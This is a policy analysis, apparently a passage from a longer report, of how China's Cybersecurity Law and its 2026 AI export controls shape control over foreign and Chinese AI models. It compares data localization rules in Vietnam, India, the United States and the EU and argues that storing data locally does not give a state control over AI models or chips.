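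Different rules apply when a public body uses a foreign model internally. Suppose a hospital wants an American model to summarize patient records for its doctors. The generative AI measures do not apply, because the hospital is not offering the model to the public. But if the authorities have designated the hospital's systems as critical infrastructure, the Cybersecurity Law could apply in two ways. If the purchase might affect national security, the hospital would need a cybersecurity review under Article 35 before buying the service. If the model ran on servers abroad, sending it the records would also count as a data export under Article 37. The Cybersecurity Law did not originally mention AI, but in this case it gives the government more control over foreign models than the AI rules do.

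### Chips

The Chinese government can restrict the use of foreign chips through both the Cybersecurity Law and state funding. In 2023, the CAC used the law's review system to stop critical operators from buying Micron's memory chips. In late 2025, the government imposed a broader restriction, telling new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report summarized in *China blocks ByteDance from Nvidia chip use*. As that title indicates, the government also put pressure on ByteDance, a private company that had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other company in China.

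The legal basis for the funding condition is unclear. A government can attach conditions to its own money without a security review, so it would not need Article 35. That does not explain the restriction on ByteDance, unless its data centers also received public money. The generative AI measures do not provide a legal basis for the restriction either, because they only "encourage" the use of secure and reliable chips.

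### Chinese models abroad

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that China might restrict foreign access to its best AI models (Fanny Potkin, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The Straits Times republished the story the next day. Three unnamed people said officials had spent the past month discussing the idea with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered limits on both closed models and more open ones, including models not yet released. But the sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

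The proposal that the commerce ministry published on 16 October was narrower. It would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. They would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. A customer in Brazil could keep using a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but a company installing a new model with restricted technology on a Brazilian server might need an export license.

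The ministry's draft would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict exports of 26 others across AI, biomedicine and solar, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, as well as AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense or core government work.

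The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day it appeared. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek, so the registration did not open the market to it. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that the same account said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". This reassurance came from a state-linked source and concerned two companies, and a developer with a more sensitive model may be treated differently.

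These controls rest on China's foreign trade law, which the commerce ministry administers, not on the Cybersecurity Law. Other moves to keep AI in the country didn't rely on the Cybersecurity Law either. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

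The proposed ban on exporting models trained on sensitive data comes closest to Article 37 in purpose. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so sending one abroad might also send out information that the data rules were meant to keep in China. However, the CAC counts it as an export when someone abroad views data on a server in Shanghai, while the commerce ministry's draft does not count it as one when someone abroad uses a model on the same server, presumably because the user gets the model's answers but the model stays in China.

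## Whether other states followed China's example, 2018–2026

Since China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, other governments have adopted data rules that resemble parts of it. The resemblance could have at least four explanations, and different evidence would support each one.

Legislators in other states may have copied Chinese text. Evidence of copying would be a later law that shares wording or unusual categories with China's and, ideally, a drafting document that cites the Chinese law. A shared aim is weak evidence, since Russia adopted its localization law before China passed the Cybersecurity Law.

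Chinese companies may have spread Chinese practice by building other countries' networks, data centers and apps. If so, countries that rely heavily on Chinese suppliers should have changed their rules after the suppliers arrived, and the drafting history should show some link between the changes and the suppliers.

If a government restricted data because a rival had done so, its rule would probably single out that rival, and its officials would cite the rival's restrictions as a reason.

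Finally, a government may have had its own reasons, such as giving the police access to data, supervising banks or helping local companies. Older domestic rules with the same purpose would be good evidence of that.

### Market power and the "Beijing Effect"

Cory made the broadest case for Chinese influence in his April 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission. He argued that China's approach spreads through "adoption, imitation, and the gravitational pull of market dominance", even if Beijing is not trying to export its ideology. Chinese platforms held about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024, and Chinese companies have built undersea cables, data centers and 5G networks in Southeast Asia and beyond. These companies also have a commercial reason to favor localization, since Chinese cloud providers promote local storage to customers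 in the region while American providers lobby against localization there.

Cory also pointed to the Beijing-based World Data Organization, which held its founding assembly on 30 March 2026 and has more than 200 members from over 40 countries. It aims to shape standards and coordinate policy but can't make binding rules. Cory acknowledged that it might achieve little.

Cory's evidence is stronger on market share than on imitation, because he doesn't trace any foreign statute to a Chinese one. Indonesia, one of his examples, loosened its localization rules after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect. He cites Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 as a localization mandate, but it relaxed a 2012 rule and let most private companies store data abroad. Cory also notes that local storage laws can conflict with Chinese demands for data that Chinese companies hold overseas. A government might adopt such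 a law partly to keep its citizens' data from Beijing.

The legal scholars Erie and Streinz, in *The Beijing Effect* (2021), put more weight on infrastructure. Their title plays on the "Brussels Effect", Anu Bradford's term for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper than several. Erie and Streinz argue that Chinese data law does not spread this way, because foreign companies prefer to confine its costs to their Chinese operations. In 2020, for example, Chinese authorities demanded that the video-call company Zoom shut down meetings commemorating the Tiananmen Square protests. Zoom closed the accounts of hosts in the United States and Hong Kong, then apologized and promised technology to block individual participants by location, which would let it obey Chinese law in mainland China without applying it elsewhere.

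Erie and Streinz describe three other ways in which China influences data rules abroad. Governments imitate its principle of state control over data, though each applies it differently rather than copying China's laws. Chinese companies also help set technical standards and build digital infrastructure in developing countries. Erie and Streinz think most developing countries will find "data sovereignty" illusory. A government can order companies to keep data in the country, but if Chinese companies supply the network and the data center, the Chinese party-state may still have influence over those suppliers.

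This account explains why countries with Chinese infrastructure can have quite different laws, but it is hard to test because it fits such different outcomes. Erie and Streinz conducted interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020 and found that the country's data rules, like China's, put national security ahead of privacy. Many governments do that without Chinese help. To show that infrastructure made the difference, researchers would need to compare Pakistan with a similar country that bought its equipment elsewhere.

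Sheehan found little sign that China designed its AI rules for export. In 2023 he concluded, from the texts and from conversations with people involved in Chinese policy, that being a global model was a "nice-to-have". Regulators began with recommendation algorithms, which were not a major topic in the international debate on AI, and the rules did not use the term "artificial intelligence". Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it progressed so slowly that China had to go first.

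That is good evidence about China's motives, but a country can influence others without trying to. Sheehan himself expected the rules to spread through default settings in Chinese products and to affect, for example, what a language model in Indonesia will write. Indonesians would then be subject to Chinese content rules that their own legislature had never considered.

### Vietnam

Vietnam is the most plausible case of copying. Like China, it is a one-party communist state, and it passed a Cybersecurity Law in June 2018, a year after China's took effect. But its data localization clause, Article 26.3, shares little with China's Article 37 beyond the basic idea. The table draws on the text in Tilleke & Gibbins' *What Do Vietnam's New Data Localization Requirements Mean for Domestic Enterprises* and on the current rules in the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law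 on Cybersecurity* (2026).

| | China, 2016 law | Vietnam, 2018 law | Vietnam, 2026 decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must store data in the country | Operators of critical information infrastructure | Domestic and foreign online services that collect or process user data | Domestic companies, and foreign ones that the public security minister orders to do so |
| Which data | Personal information and important data | Personal information, users' relationships and data that users generate | Personal information and account data, such as login times and card details |
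| Conditions for sending copies abroad | Business necessity and a security assessment | None in the article | None in the storage rules |

Vietnam also had its own precedent in Decree 72 of 2013, which required social networks and some other online services to keep at least one server in the country so that officials could inspect the information on it.

Vietnam's authorities could not apply many of the 2018 law's security measures until the government issued a decree in August 2022, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *How cybersecurity clarity can be provided through fresh decree* (2022). The similar delay in China's law is weak evidence of copying, because Vietnamese laws often depend on later decrees.

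Vietnam replaced the law on 10 December 2025, and the new one took effect on 1 July 2026. It keeps localization, as MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025) reported, but the August 2026 decree treats foreign companies differently from how China treats critical operators. For example, suppose people post material that is illegal in Vietnam on a foreign video app, and the company ignores three written requests for cooperation that the cybersecurity police send within six months. The minister of public security can then order the company to store its Vietnamese users' data in Vietnam and open a local office. The company has 12 months to comply. Foreign companies that cooperate with the police don't have to do either.

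Local storage is therefore a penalty for foreign companies that disobey the police. This fits a domestic motive, as does the choice of regulator. The Ministry of Public Security proposed the decree and enforces most of it, whereas in China the CAC has the leading role. Vietnam may also have had less freedom to copy China because it belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that lets members require local computing facilities only when necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. Erie and Streinz argue that this limits how far members can follow the Chinese approach.

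Vietnam's decree also has a counterpart to China's purchase reviews. Anyone building or upgrading an information system critical to national security must submit the design for approval. The decree lists what the assessors examine and normally gives them 25 working days after accepting the file, whereas China's Article 35 gave neither criteria nor a deadline.

Vietnam's 2024 Data Law, in force since 1 July 2025, provides the best evidence of copying. Its implementing decree sets special rules for "core data" and "important data". Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* describes these as information affecting national security, defense, foreign relations, macroeconomic stability or public health. China's Data Security Law uses the same two labels, and its category of important data covers similar information. Few other countries divide data this way, so Vietnamese drafters probably borrowed from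 the Chinese system. If so, the Cybersecurity Law influenced them only indirectly, because it left "important data" undefined and did not mention "core data".

Vietnam did not take its approach to AI from China. Its legislature passed an AI Law on the same day as the new Cybersecurity Law (Nishimura & Asahi, 2026). The AI Law is a single statute that sorts AI systems by risk, so it is closer to the EU's AI Act than to China's three separate sets of rules. Vietnam seems to choose from several foreign models depending on the subject.

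### India

On 6 April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered payment companies to store all their payment data in India and gave them six months to comply. It said it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data. If a card company kept Indian transaction records only in the United States, the Reserve Bank might have to rely on the company or on American authorities to get them.

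The order suits that purpose because it applies to a single industry and covers the full details of each transaction. In 2019 the bank clarified that companies could process a domestic payment abroad, but had to delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. For domestic payments, this rule is stricter than China's Article 37, which lets a company keep data abroad after passing an assessment. The bank enforced the order in 2021 by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers until they complied.

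A bank supervisor's wish to see payment records is enough to explain India's order to store them in the country. India already had a similar rule for company accounts. Regulations from 2014 require companies that keep their accounts electronically to hold a backup on a server in India. Protectionism may also have played a part, since the order cost foreign card networks more than domestic payment companies that already kept their data in India.

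Chinese influence is harder to find. Cory reports that Alibaba Cloud's general manager for India called the government's push for localization "a big opportunity". This shows that the company hoped to profit from the policy, but not that the company caused it. The opportunity did not last, as Alibaba Cloud closed its Mumbai data centers in 2024.

India has also moved away from localization in its general privacy law. A 2018 draft would have required companies to keep copies of personal data in India. The act Parliament passed in 2023 instead allows transfers abroad except to countries the government restricts. However, rules issued in November 2025 let the government require some large companies to keep specified data in India.

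### The United States

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, which took effect on 8 April 2025, is openly aimed at China. It restricts access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by people or companies linked to them. For example, an American company may not sell the genomes of more than 100 Americans to a Chinese data broker. It could sell them to a French laboratory if the contract barred the laboratory from passing them on to a country on the list. China's data export rules, by contrast, require the same procedure for sending data to France as for sending it to the United States.

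The rule controls who gets the data but doesn't require companies to store it in the United States, whereas Article 37 controls where data is stored.

Sacks, Luo and Webster (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, set out both countries' restrictions side by side just after the Justice Department proposed the rule. Until then, the US government had mainly dealt with such risks case by case, when a foreign company invested in an American business or applied for a telecom license. The new rule was the first general restriction on data transfers to particular countries. Sacks and colleagues saw "slight convergence" after China proposed relaxing its data export rules in September 2023 and the United States, a month later, withdrew its support for guarantees of free data flows in World Trade Organization talks.

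Similarities between Chinese and foreign rules can wrongly suggest that other states copied China. In 2021, China set a threshold of a million users for reviewing companies' share listings abroad. American regulations had already made data on a million people a reason to examine foreign investments in February 2020. If either country copied the number, it was China, though both may have just picked a round figure.

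The rule is clearly a response to China, but mainly to the danger that China would obtain Americans' data. The stated concern was that data brokers could legally sell this data in bulk. That danger would exist even if China let its own data leave freely. Some American politicians do object to the imbalance in access. In *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing where Cory testified, commissioner Leland Miller complained that Chinese scientists could use American genomic databases while China kept similar data from foreigners. But Miller spoke a year after the rule took effect, so his complaint is weak evidence of why officials wrote it.

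### The European Union

The EU's main worry about AI sovereignty has been its dependence on American technology, and one of its responses was to build more computing power. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the regulation on the EU's shared supercomputers to support "AI gigafactories" as well. These are data centers for training and running the largest models, with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted the change in January 2026.

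This European law provides public investment in computing power and sets conditions on who takes part. It doesn't tell companies where to store data, and it doesn't restrict foreign models or AI services. China's new Article 20, in force from the same month, has a similar aim, but the European proposal came first and the two have little else in common. Europe's shortage of computing power is enough to explain the law.

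### Why storing data does not bring control of AI

Data localization gives a state power over the data on local servers, but an AI service also needs a trained model and the chips to run it, and the state may control neither.

Suppose a bank in Hanoi keeps its customers' records in Vietnam but answers their questions with an American model running on servers in Oregon. Vietnamese police can demand the records, but the American developer decides how the model answers, when to replace it and whether to serve Vietnam. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that leading American AI companies already block their services in China. He said China was reluctant to depend on American models partly because the United States could cut off access in a conflict, or someone could tamper with the models to harm Chinese interests. China's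 data localization rules, which are among the strictest in the world, don't remove either risk.

A ban on exporting data would give Vietnam more influence than a duty to keep a local copy. If a Vietnamese bank could not send records abroad, the American company supplying its AI model would have to run the model in Vietnam or lose the customer. But the company would probably keep control of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. It could also end the contract or refuse to update the model.

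The bank could avoid that by downloading a model whose developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do. The developer could not then switch it off. But Vietnamese officials could not read the weights as they would a customer file, so they would struggle to find every bias or hidden flaw. If the developer had trained the model to follow Chinese content rules, some of those limits could remain when it ran on a Vietnamese server. A localization law would not prevent this kind of influence, which Sheehan expected from Chinese exports.

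The bank would also need advanced AI chips, which Vietnam does not make. A foreign government could not easily take back chips already delivered, but it could stop the sale of replacements. The EU's gigafactories have the same weakness, since no European chipmaker can replace Nvidia for training the largest models.

The European Commission made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it published a scale from 0 to 4 for judging cloud services that EU institutions might buy. At level 2, "data sovereignty", EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but the service depends heavily on suppliers outside the EU. Level 4 requires complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. An AI service could keep all its data in Europe and still fall well short of level 4 if it ran an American model on American chips.
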